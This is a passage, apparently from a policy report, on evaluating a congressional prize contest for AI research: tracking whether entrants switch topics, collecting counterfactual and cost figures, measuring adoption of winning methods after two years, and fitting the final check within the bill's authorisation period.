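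The prizes might also draw researchers away from the comparison topics, which would make the gain look larger than it is. Victorian inventors showed no significant tendency to switch, but AI researchers can change topics much faster than a manufacturer can switch from ploughs to reapers. The evaluator should record what entrants worked on before and after the contest.

Entrants should say at registration what they would do if there were no prize, and report their costs at the end whether they win or lose. The registration answers will be imperfect, since people who want the contest to continue may exaggerate its importance. The cost figures would let Congress compare the total cost of the research, including the losers' spending, with what a grant programme paid for similar work.

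The last measure should be adoption after two years. The evaluator could count organisations that use a winning method and had no part in developing it, check whether the released code still runs, and test the method on models that didn't exist during the contest. Downloads are a poor substitute for counting organisations, because people download many programs they never use. The evaluator should also ask users what they would have used otherwise, since a free tool may replace another that was just as good.

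If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and the contest took 12 to 18 months, the two-year check would fall in 2031, after the bill's authorisation had run out. The department would have to set aside the money and hire the evaluator before then, and promise Congress a second report that the bill doesn't require.
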